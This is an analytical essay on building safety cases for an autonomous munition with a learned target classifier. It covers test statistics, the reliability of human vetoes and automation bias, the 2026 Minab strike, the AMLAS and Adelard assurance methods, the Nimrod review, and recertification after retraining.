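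Defenders of a new weapon may reply that its absolute failure rate doesn't matter as long as it does no worse than soldiers and existing weapons, which also hit the wrong things. Dong and colleagues cite precedents from other fields. French law requires a new railway system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and a new medical device in the United States must be substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

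A poor baseline reduces the amount of testing needed. If good records showed that crews attack the wrong object on 2% of comparable missions, 150 sorties without a failure would be enough to show that the munition does no worse. Such records are hard to get. Zhao and colleagues could compare cars with human drivers because the US government publishes deaths per mile. Dong and colleagues wanted to compare their underwater robot with human divers and remote operators, but warned that a lack of data could prevent it. To work out how often soldiers mistake tractors for tanks, an army would need to know how often they could have made that mistake, including the times they correctly held fire, which few people would have any reason to record.

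Without such records, the army would have to test both. Suppose crews and munitions really do have the same failure rate p, and the testers want to show that the munition's rate is higher by no more than a margin d. To have an 80% chance of showing this at 95% confidence, they need roughly

n ≈ 12.4 × p(1 − p)/d²

missions for each. If both fail 2% of the time and the margin is one percentage point, that is about 2,400 missions each. If both fail once in 1,000 missions and the margin is half of that rate, it is nearly 50,000 each, far more than the 3,000 needed for the absolute claim. The comparison saves testing only when the baseline is bad or already well documented.

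Testers could reduce these numbers by showing crews and the classifier the same recorded footage, so that differences between scenes don't affect the comparison. But a person studying a screen in a quiet room may perform very differently from one who is tired and under fire. The footage must also come from the conditions in which the munition will fly.

Crews and classifiers with the same average failure rate can also cause different patterns of harm. Fifty copies of one classifier will probably all make the same mistake about an unusual harvester, which fifty crews probably would not. And if the munition is cheap enough for an army to send it on ten times as many missions, the same failure rate per mission produces ten times as many unintended attacks.

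## Can a human supervisor be counted on as a safeguard?

Several of the earlier calculations assumed that an operator would stop most of the classifier's mistakes. Safety engineers call this claiming credit for the operator, meaning that they reduce the estimated risk by the share of errors they expect the operator to catch. The fault tree assumed that the operator would recognise 98% of the errors, and a real safety case would have to support that figure.

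How much has to go right depends on what the operator does. If the munition needs approval for each attack, silence means no attack, so a slow operator or a broken link costs a target but kills nobody. If the operator can only veto, silence means the attack goes ahead. An abort is a veto given during the dive, when the least time remains. Credit for approval therefore depends mostly on judgement, while credit for a veto or an abort needs everything in this table:

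| Requirement | Evidence for it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Measured response times, compared with the time the attack leaves | Three munitions dive at once |
| Independent information | The operator's miss rate on objects that the classifier got wrong | The operator has only the classifier's picture and label |
| A working link | Records of delays and losses under jamming | The link drops during the dive |
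| Training | Exercises that include wrong nominations | The operator has practised only on correct ones |
| A usable control | Trials with tired operators wearing gloves | The abort button is two menus deep |

The chance that a veto stops a mistaken attack is

P(link works) × P(operator has time) × P(operator recognises the mistake) × P(command takes effect),

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. With 97%, 95%, 90% and 99%, the result is 82%. Each figure looks respectable, but nearly one mistaken attack in five still goes ahead. To stop 95% of them, the four steps would have to average almost 99%.

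### How many seconds are left?

Engineers can estimate the operator's time by working back from the last point at which the munition can turn away:

T = (D − D_abort)/V − t_delay − t_attention.

D is the distance to the object when the munition nominates it, D_abort is the distance at which an abort becomes impossible, and V is the speed. The delay is the time it takes for the picture to reach the operator and the command to come back. The last term is the time the operator needs to look up from something else.

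Suppose the munition nominates an object 1,000 metres away, flies at 40 metres per second and cannot turn away in the last 200 metres. That leaves 20 seconds to call it off. If the link takes 3 seconds in total and the operator takes 5 to look up, 12 remain for the decision. If haze delays the nomination until 600 metres, only 2 seconds remain, and a hazy picture takes longer to judge. If the munition speeds up to 60 metres per second in its dive, the original 12 seconds shrink to about 5.

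The average response time doesn't show how many vetoes will arrive in time. If operators have at most 12 seconds to veto a strike, and they take 8 seconds on average but one in ten takes more than 12, at least a tenth of the vetoes will arrive too late. A munition that needs approval before it strikes mostly avoids this problem because it can circle while the operator decides, as long as it has battery power and the target vehicle stays in view.

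### The West Point experiment

Even an operator with enough time may accept a wrong answer because a computer gave it. Psychologists call this automation bias. It includes acting on wrong advice (commission) and failing to act because the system raised no alarm (omission).

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report what they describe as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point had to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with 7 or 10 seconds each. They gave an answer, usually received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people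 aged 25 or under with some university education, from an identical experiment in nine countries in 2022.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

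This is encouraging for military training, but the comparison does not show that training made the difference. The cadets knew more about AI and were better at the task. They got 77% of practice answers right, while the civilians got 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but people who can barely do a task have little reason to trust their own answer over a computer's.

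A safety case also needs a different number. The study counts people who had the right answer and abandoned it. A cadet who was wrong from the start and then received the same wrong answer from the AI had nothing to switch, but in a weapon that attack would go ahead too. If cadets made as many mistakes in the timed rounds as in practice, about 23% would start out wrong and another 8% would be talked into it, so they would miss about 31% of the AI's errors. In the fault tree, with the link down 3% of the time, the chance of attacking a non-target would be

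0.0198 × (1 − 0.97 × 0.69) ≈ 0.0065,

or about one sortie in 150 instead of one in 1,000. This is only an illustration, since students identifying drawings for a little course credit are not drone operators. But it does suggest that a 2% miss rate needs evidence.

The same study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure may overstate their distrust of AI. The researchers defined following advice as changing one's answer, and the totals suggest that they counted people who were already right and kept their answer as rejecting it. The researchers caution that the measure can't separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

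More important for the munition, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers told them that the adviser had been extensively tested. That is a reasonable response to evidence, but it means that good test results for the classifier can make the operator a weaker check on it. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If each sortie finds one real vehicle and 2% of sorties include a false nomination, the operator will see about 50 correct nominations for every wrong one.

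The cadets may also have done better because they committed to an answer before they saw the advice. A munition's operator normally sees the label first. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) cites earlier research which found that showing people the AI's answer after they have given their own reduces over-reliance but slows them down. Designers could hide the label until the operator has judged the picture, if the attack leaves enough time.

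### Testing the operator

Developers can measure how often an operator misses errors by planting some. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes exercises in which an AI system deliberately makes mild and severe errors while supervisors check whether the operator reports them. Its military example is hypothetical, but the method would suit the munition well. To claim with 95% confidence that operators miss at most 2% of false nominations, testers need operators to catch every one of about 150 planted ones. The classifier would take 7,500 sorties to produce 150 false nominations on its own.

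As with the second image check, the planted mistakes should be objects the classifier has actually nominated by mistake. Crews who know drills happen may also be more alert than they would be in the third week of a battle, when nobody has time for drills.

Drills would also help settle whether a person and a machine together do better than either alone. There is surprisingly little direct military evidence on this, and Kahn and colleagues did not test it. They cite a US Army corps that used the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI-enabled targeting software. With 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had over 2,000 support staff. That is an impressive gain in output per person, but it doesn't show that the smaller team made fewer mistakes.

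A supervisor who can only veto attacks cannot add to the classifier's mistaken ones, so the pair should be at least as safe as the classifier alone. The pair may still be worse than a careful person working alone if the label "tank" changes what the supervisor sees. A supervisor with wider powers can make things worse by overruling a machine that is right. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. The Patriot crews of 2003 had the opposite problem, accepting identifications that were wrong.

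### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an attack destroyed a primary school in Minab. The targeting involved decision-support software and human approval. The case is relevant to human supervision because people were checking targets at great speed. No weapon selected its own target, so the strike provides no error rate for autonomous weapons.

The basic facts of the Iran school strike are well supported. The monitoring group Airwars identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (Associated Press, 2026). The school stood inside the walls of a Revolutionary Guard compound and had been part of the base until it was fenced off over a decade ago. An initial US military inquiry found that American forces were likely responsible, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon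 release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

A US official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school up to seven years earlier, but that the people who developed the targets did not know. A former Pentagon official said that the military's no-strike list of protected sites was known to be out of date, and that cuts to a civilian protection office had stopped its work updating the list.

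The role of AI is disputed. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials who say that people chose the compound in advance and that reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the attack. Much of this account is based on normal practice rather than records from that day. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. Erfan's newsletter is partisan, and its headline overstates this finding by naming only AI. Both accounts could be true if people picked the target and then relied on software for checks that analysts used to do. Sources also disagree about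 whether planners took the building for a factory or were aiming at an arms depot nearby, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March.

The Pentagon has released very little. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, testified in May that the inquiry was complex because the school was on an active missile base. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." In July a Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

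US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't measure the time spent on each target, since many teams worked in parallel and planners had prepared some targets long before. But giving 1,000 targets a final half-hour review each would take 500 hours of work, or about 21 reviews in progress at every moment of the day. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed the targets or how long they took. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time for review was "exceedingly small".

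More time might not have saved the school. According to Albergotti, satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare them with older images had little reason to doubt the record. Adding more reviewers does not add an independent check if they all use the same out-of-date database. An internet search could have revealed the school. So could software that compares old and new images, which reviewers could request if they noticed an anomaly, but it is unclear whether anyone did. A safety case that relies on human review should therefore state which sources reviewers consult beyond those used for the original nomination.

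Such mistakes can also happen without AI or an unusual tempo. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021.

### Certifying the weapon like a crew

If operators are such uncertain safeguards, developers could try to show that the weapon is safe without them. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, propose a way to do this for the Royal Navy. In British practice, equipment authorities show that a machine is "safe to operate" and training authorities make sure that people "operate safely", much as a car needs a roadworthiness certificate and its driver needs a licence. An autonomous system takes over some of the operator's job, so the paper adds a third finding, that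 the system is "safe to operate itself safely".

The project would first have to answer a series of go/no-go questions, including whether the system needs to be autonomous at all. The system would then get interim accreditation for a particular environment. Extensive use with consistent, documented results could earn it full accreditation, which the Navy could withdraw at any time.

Asking that question early is sensible, and the scheme makes specialists who understand the training data responsible for it. But the analogy with a driving licence is weak on generalisation, which matters most for a munition. A driving examiner can learn a lot in under an hour because people generalise in familiar ways, and a learner who stops for a child in a red coat will also stop for one in a blue coat. A classifier that handles one make of tractor may fail on another. The same accredited classifier could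 also be installed in fifty munitions, whereas a licence covers only one driver.

Spayne and colleagues give no figure for how much satisfactory use is enough, and they accept that full assurance is unattainable because nobody can predict how the weapon will respond to new situations. If the weapon is armed under interim accreditation while it flies the 3,000 sorties that support a claim of one in 1,000, people on the ground bear the risk of the test. The proposal is also preliminary doctoral research that Spayne and colleagues were still validating through interviews. Interviews can show whether officials find the scheme workable, but not whether it would keep an unsafe weapon out of service.

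The interviewees wanted the level of autonomy to be adjustable. This still depends on an operator being alert enough to reduce it.

### Judgement or nominal approval?

UK Ministry of Defence policy is that people must keep meaningful control of military AI through "context-appropriate human involvement". There is a good engineering reason for this as well as a moral one, because an operator may know things that no camera on the munition can detect, such as that a ceasefire began ten minutes ago or that refugees are on the road. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* likewise argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation.

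Critics answer that approval can become a formality. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI amplifies existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement. Relying on approval damages a safety case because, once the operator is credited with stopping 98% of mistakes, a better sensor or a stricter threshold appears to add very little, so nobody pays for it.

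The critics are right that an operator adds little protection by looking again at the same picture the weapon used, but the defenders are right that an operator can know things the weapon doesn't. A safety case can credit the operator with recognising tractors only at the rate measured in drills, and leave the operator in charge of matters such as ceasefires without assigning a success rate. It should also state the risk with no operator at all, so that officials can see how much depends on one person.

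For the munition, that risk is about 2% per sortie. If the supervisor misses 31% of errors, as in the illustration from the cadets, engineers would have to cut false nominations from one in 10,000 non-targets to about one in 66,000 to keep mistaken attacks below one sortie in 1,000.

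## How is the whole argument put together, and does it survive an update?

A safety case must explain how the hazard analysis, monitor, test results and record of operator drills together support the claim that the munition is acceptably safe. Two British groups have published methods for writing that explanation when part of the system is learned. AMLAS, from the University of York, covers the learned component. The templates that the consultancy Adelard wrote for Dstl cover more of the surrounding system, including what happens when it changes.

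### From a hazard to a trained model

AMLAS stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set it out in six stages. Developers work through them while they build the component, and go back when a later stage turns up a problem. Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a partly written argument with blanks for the system's own details and evidence. For the munition's classifier, the stages would go roughly like this:

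| Stage | What the developers do | Evidence for the munition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Work out what the system needs from the component, whatever technology it uses | The harm a false nomination can lead to, and how many the rest of the design can tolerate |
| 2. Requirements | Turn that need into targets they can measure on a model | A limit of one false nomination per 10,000 non-targets in every permitted condition, and a review of whether that limit is right |
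| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check separate images for training, internal tests and final verification | Records of where the images came from, who labelled them and what is missing |
| 4. Model learning | Train several candidates and choose one | A log of each choice and the reason for it, with internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Test the chosen model on images that played no part in its development | Results for each kind of object and condition, with proofs where they are possible |
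| 6. Deployment | Install the model, test it again on the real hardware and monitor it in use | Results from the munition's own camera and processor, and a log of assumptions to watch |

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the method for a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. It starts from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful human driver, and arrives at three requirements. The detector must find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, and the detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

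At 30 frames a second, a limit of 1% still allows the car to detect a sign that isn't there about every three seconds. That limit makes sense only if later software combines several frames before the car brakes. Combining frames would also protect the munition from momentary errors, such as a flash of sunlight on a windscreen. It would help less with a tractor that resembles a tank, because the resemblance will probably persist in successive frames.

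In the second stage, Paterson and colleagues convert the three requirements into one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This standard score combines missed signs, false signs and position errors, so a detector could reach it by finding nearly every sign while reporting too many false ones. They acknowledge that a single threshold can rarely represent safety, and they expect developers to show that meeting the score also meets the original requirements. For the munition, keeping the false nomination rate as a separate target would be simpler.

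For the third stage, Paterson and colleagues list six features that could affect the detector, such as rain, fog and damage to the sign, with three or four levels of each. That makes 1,728 combinations, and they want images of every one that can occur. In their example, the available images came from Germany and included signs that British roads don't have. Too few showed heavy rain, so the developers added synthetic ones. For verification, they want images that over-represent difficult but realistic cases, collected with an "adversarial mindset". These images help find weaknesses, but the detector's raw error rate on them will not match its error rate in real use.

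In the last stage, Paterson and colleagues repeat the verification on the target hardware. A small processor may store the weights less precisely than the computer that trained the model, so the model used in flight may differ slightly from the one that passed verification. They also report that a new hazard in a prostate cancer tool built with AMLAS emerged only after deployment, when the tool correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the tissue.

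AMLAS mainly covers components that developers train on labelled examples and then stop training. Researchers have applied it to a sepsis treatment tool trained by trial and reward, but Paterson and colleagues say it needs adapting for that kind of learning, so it would suit a learned engagement planner less well than the classifier. They also list open questions, including how to justify data requirements on safety grounds. A team can require 2,000 images of harvesters, but there is no general way to show why that many is enough.

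AMLAS also doesn't check the system's own safety requirements, which it takes as given. If the hazard analysis never mentioned harvesters, developers could complete all six stages without noticing the omission. York's companion method, SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), addresses the whole system. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), which builds on SACE, describes it as an iterative, eight-stage method that derives safety requirements by analysing the system in its environment. For the munition, the SACE argument would cover the operator, the monitor and the fallbacks, and the AMLAS argument for the classifier would support it. The railway paper also describes SACE's environments as "complex but known". This description fits a battlefield less well than a railway, because the opponent is trying to make the environment unfamiliar.

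### Templates with room for doubt

In the Adelard templates, Bloomfield and colleagues start from the claim that the system is acceptably safe and divide it by time. They argue that the safety requirements are right, that the system meets them when it enters service, and that it will go on meeting them. The templates fill in parts of this structure:

- The requirements template covers whether the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. A requirement to "detect vehicles" might be valid but too vague to test.
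- The hazard analysis template covers what goes into the analysis (risk criteria, method and expertise) and what comes out (accident scenarios, causes and controls).
- The monitor template has separate claims that the learned sensor works, that the guards notice when the system is leaving its permitted limits, and that the recovery action brings it back. A side claim, which justifies a step in the argument, explains why the three are enough in combination.
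- The sensor template sets evidence from trials beside claims about the algorithm, tools, data and training process.
- The change template covers whether each change is a good idea, whether engineers make and deploy it correctly, and whether the organisation can handle further changes.

Paterson and colleagues criticise these templates, along with two other proposals, for not explaining how to link the argument to model development. The criticism is fair, and AMLAS is the better list of tasks, though the Adelard templates are more useful for finding possible flaws in the argument. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops at which experts looked for defeaters, and they distinguish two types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a trial in which the munition dived at a tractor. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence doesn't support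 the claim, such as the discovery that every trial took place in July. Engineers include both types in the argument and answer them with more evidence or a narrower claim.

The report also gives examples of claims that seemed plausible for learned sensors in 2021. One is that a detector correctly identifies 95% of traffic lights in Vitoria, with 60% confidence. The claim is modest, but it specifies the location and the level of confidence.

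### An argument for the munition

Suppose the top claim for the version of the munition that needs approval for each vehicle is that it makes an unintended attack on at most one sortie in 1,000 when a unit launches it over farmland in daylight without snow. The developers divide this allowance among three subclaims. The chance that at least one of the three failures occurs cannot exceed the sum of their individual chances, so the division is valid even if the failures are related.

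| Subclaim | Allowance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation: in clear air with working sensors, the munition hardly ever attacks a non-target | 1 sortie in 2,000 | 30,000 non-targets without a false nomination; 120 planted errors, all caught by operators |
| Degraded conditions: in smoke or jamming, or with a faulty camera, it keeps to its fallback rules and makes no unintended attack | 1 in 4,000 | Flights through smoke, deliberate sensor faults, battery and wind tests |
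| Constraint enforcement: it does not attack outside its area or after its time limit | 1 in 4,000 | Review and proof of the checking program, position errors measured under jamming, flights close to the boundary |

The normal-operation allowance depends on both the classifier and the operator. When false nominations occur on about 2% of sorties, operators may approve at most 2.5% of those nominations, because 0.0198 × 0.025 is just under 1 in 2,000.

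The allowance for degraded conditions is tighter than it looks. As before, suppose that a tenth of sorties meet smoke, which raises the chance of a false nomination to 18% if the munition fails to notice it. If the smoke also makes operators miss 40% of errors, the munition can overlook smoke on only about 3% of smoky sorties:

0.1 × 0.03 × 0.181 × 0.4 ≈ 0.0002.

That uses up most of the allowance before anyone has considered a jammed receiver or a frozen camera.

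The developers then write down reasons why the argument might be wrong.

| Defeater | Subclaim affected | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested the classifier in harvest week | Normal operation | Test it then, or forbid flights in those weeks | Can be answered |
| The munition's processor rounds the weights | Normal operation | Repeat the tests on that processor | Can be answered |
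| Operators do better in drills than in battle | Normal operation | Hide planted errors in long, tiring exercises | Assurance deficit: no exercise reproduces the stress of battle |
| An opponent puts a convincing decoy beside a farmhouse | Normal operation | Run trials against a mock opponent | Assurance deficit: the trials show how hard it is to fool the munition, not how often somebody will |
| Thin smoke misleads the classifier but does not trigger the smoke detector | Degraded conditions | Test many kinds and densities of smoke | Assurance deficit for smoke that nobody tested |
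| An opponent shifts the satellite position slowly | Constraint enforcement | Move the boundary inward by the largest shift that could go unnoticed | Can be answered, if engineers can bound that shift |
| The area check contains a coding error | Constraint enforcement | Prove the program correct and test it at the boundary | Can be answered |

More flying would not remove the deficits about decoys and battle stress, because they depend on what people will do in a war. The developers can narrow the top claim instead, for example by excluding areas where the opponent is known to use decoys. This makes the claim easier to defend but the munition less useful.

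One can also doubt whether the right people wrote the list of defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that such doubts could go on forever, and advise against adding layers out of proportion to the problem.

### Why confidence does not simply multiply

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the three subclaims. Multiplying gives 0.95³, or about 86%, as the confidence that all three are true, but this is correct only if the reasons for doubt are independent. If all three are doubted for the same reason, such as a suspicion that the test team falsified its records, the subclaims are either all true or all false, and the confidence is 95%. If at most one subclaim can be false, it is 85%.

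The difference hardly matters with three subclaims, but a full safety case may have 50. Multiplying then gives about 8%, while the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 95%.

When two lines of evidence support the same claim, multiplying their doubts together tends to make the case look too strong. Suppose the test flights leave a 10% doubt about the classifier, and so do the development records. If the doubts are independent, the chance that both are misleading is only 1%. But if the same people mislabelled the images used for both, it could still be 10%. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that a majority vote among five independent sensors, each with a precision and recall of 0.9, would score 0.991 on both measures. They add that an object missing from the training data could consistently mislead all the sensors. If 3% of objects did so, no vote could be right more than 97% of the time.

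Arithmetic also cannot account for a subclaim that nobody wrote. The munition's argument has no subclaim about a family that walks up to a tank after the operator has approved the attack. Even if all three subclaims are true, so that the classifier is right, the air is clear and the tank is inside the area, the munition could kill people whom nobody intended to attack.

Bloomfield and colleagues describe the "calculus of confidence" as a research topic. In many cases they expect reviewers to make a qualitative judgement by working through the defeaters until none seems significant. People who propose numerical methods usually support them with an example that gives a plausible answer, and seldom with an experiment showing that engineers get trustworthy results. The qualitative judgement is less precise, but a reader can see which doubts the reviewers dismissed and disagree with those decisions.

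### The Nimrod and paper safety

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Helmand province, Afghanistan, and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Although the aircraft had a safety case, fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of Nimrod XV230. It called the actual safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise.

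According to Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, the aircraft's original manufacturers wrote the whole safety case for several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or maintained Nimrods at their home base took part, and very few people there knew that the case existed. It was signed off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks were still open or inadequately mitigated, including the one that killed the crew.

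Munition developers could easily repeat both mistakes. A launch crew might know that people wipe the camera lens with a dirty sleeve, or that they tend to keep using a "daylight only" munition into dusk, but neither fact will appear in the manufacturer's training data. A modern equivalent of "safe anyway" is the assumption that an update must be fine because the last version was.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. The review recommended keeping them but renaming them "risk cases", writing them in-house, making them short and giving front-line staff a major role. Writing them in-house is harder with a learned component, because the manufacturer usually has the training data and the people who understand it. Haddon-Cave also warns about goal structuring notation, the format for diagramming arguments that AMLAS uses for its patterns. Some diagrams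 in this notation were yards long, and their complexity gave people false comfort.

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has a more basic objection. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and elsewhere, she raises the concern that safety cases may do harm even apart from their cost, mainly because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone whose job is to argue that a munition is safe will naturally collect the flights that went well. As the safety engineer Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's view on a mailing list, regulators may then adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence instead of acting as adversaries. Ladkin replied in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014) by asking why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. Perhaps some do, but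 much of their work is checking designs against detailed standards, and far less of a target classifier can be checked that way.

Supporters of safety cases accept part of the criticism. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, two of whom helped to develop AMLAS, reject the objection that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but call the risk of confirmation bias credible. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists the same bias among the main published criticisms, along with poor treatment of uncertainty and a lack of guidance on building good arguments.

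Defeaters are only a partial remedy, because a team that wants its munition approved may choose ones it can answer. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a stronger option, a counter-case written to refute the claim. An army could pay a separate team to write one and give it the classifier, the images and some flying time. If that team finds serious problems missing from the developers' list of defeaters, the list was not good enough.

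There is little direct evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues report that proponents have claimed many benefits, while critics have raised plausible objections, including anecdotal doubts about whether the work is worthwhile. It would be hard to compare safety with and without safety cases fairly, because serious accidents are rare and an industry that adopts safety cases often changes its training and inspections too. Paterson and colleagues are evaluating AMLAS through case studies, which will show whether the method is feasible and produces a clear argument, but not whether it prevents accidents.

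People also draw different lessons from the Nimrod. MIT's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses it as an example of a "Paperwork Culture" and says the accident report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor. Haddon-Cave instead blames the way people had come to write them. A competent engineer could have found the Nimrod's hazard by looking at where the fuel and the hot pipes were, but a similar inspection would not reveal which harvester a classifier mistakes for a gun. A careful safety case might therefore achieve less for the munition, even if Haddon-Cave was right about the Nimrod.

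### What retraining undoes

Suppose the munition keeps mistaking one make of combine harvester for a self-propelled gun. The developers add 500 pictures of the harvester and retrain the classifier. Retraining may also change the classifier's scores for tractors, barns and tanks.

After an update, engineers can make a change-impact argument, in which they trace which claims depend on the changed part and keep the evidence for the rest. If the classifier is replaced, the evidence for constraint enforcement still holds, but the count of 30,000 non-targets has to start again. The operator drills also have to be repeated, because the errors planted in them were ones the old classifier had made, and the new one's errors may be harder to spot.

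Part of the evidence covering degraded conditions still holds after the model is updated. A smoke detector that measures brightness and edges works as before, but one that depends on the classifier's confidence may not. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a network that learns to output a confidence value with each answer. They note that any change to the model requires recalibrating the threshold for that value, which may be impractical for some uses.

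Sofia and colleagues want to build on this idea with incremental certification, in which reviewers re-examine only the arguments affected by a change to one module. This would save a lot of work when engineers replace a radio, but less when they retrain the classifier, because that part of the argument relies on the evidence that takes the most work to produce.

The simplest alternative is to freeze the model, as British regulators prefer, so that every sortie adds evidence about the same classifier. But older evidence becomes less relevant as the opponent changes camouflage or buys new vehicles. Bloomfield and colleagues note that not updating may be the greater risk if engineers have found a critical flaw, and recommend investigating both updating and not updating. Leaving the model unchanged is hard to defend if, for example, the munition is known to attack harvesters.

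### Testing an update quickly

The quickest check is to rerun a suite of regression tests. For the munition, the suite could include the recorded video from every test flight, which a computer can replay through a new classifier far faster than the flights could be repeated. The suite is good at catching large mistakes but can miss smaller ones. If retraining makes the classifier nominate 2% of images of a certain tractor, and the suite has 50 such images, the chance that the classifier passes all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

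Repeated use weakens the suite further. Suppose an unacceptable classifier has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If developers train 20 unacceptable candidates and release the first that passes, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

AMLAS is meant to prevent this by keeping the verification images away from the developers. That separation is hard to maintain with weekly updates, because the developers learn something about the images from each failure and will want to train on the objects that caused it.

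Staged release adds evidence from real use. An army might install the update first in a few munitions without warheads, then in one unit's munitions and finally in all of them. If the update had raised false nominations to 1 in 100 objects, the crew would probably notice on the first day. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000 would be much harder to notice. At the higher rate, ten sorties with 200 non-targets each would produce no false nominations about 37% of the time.

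Staging also means that several versions are in service at once. Bloomfield and colleagues want procedures to keep the interactions between versions safe. The munition's operator would at least need to know which version is flying, because what they learned last week about its errors may no longer apply.

Another approach is to update the safety case continuously. *ACCESS* (2024) proposes developing systems around an assurance case that evolves with them, and moving some checking from development into operation. Its example is an underwater vehicle whose safety controller has formal verification evidence. Paterson and colleagues cite similar work on uncrewed aircraft that taxi by themselves, whose designers defined measures to monitor during use and recovery actions to go with them.

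For the munition, the case might assume that no more than 5% of images look unfamiliar. If the figure rose to 20% for three days, software could mark the normal-operation claim as unsupported and limit flights until somebody investigated. That would be much faster than waiting for the periodic review in the ASEMS safety case procedure. But the software can measure only what the munition records, so people would still have to inspect what it nominated to establish how many nominations were wrong.

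### Hardware for decades, software for days

Sofia and colleagues call the underlying problem the "lifecycle paradox". Armed forces buy large platforms to last for decades, while software changes within days or weeks and AI models may change within hours. In their example, a system certified in 2025 will have to carry models trained on 2040 data without a full recertification. They also say every retraining run needs fresh evidence that the system is still safe.

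Satisfying both demands is hard. At ten test sorties a day, the 150 sorties that supply 30,000 non-targets take 15 days. If the developers retrain every week, each version is out of date before its tests finish. Sofia and colleagues rely heavily on simulation to close the gap, and their plan schedules incremental certification for 2027 to 2029.

Some updates can go out in days without invalidating the old evidence. If the developers only raise the classifier's nomination threshold from 0.95 to 0.97, every object it nominates is one it would have nominated before. Its rate of false nominations per object cannot rise, so the old upper limit still holds. The same is true if they keep the old classifier and add a second one, trained on harvesters, that can only veto nominations. They could therefore stop most attacks on the harvester within a week and retrain properly later. Bloomfield and colleagues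 similarly suggest agreeing in advance how far particular settings may move in systems that change too often for each change to be reviewed.

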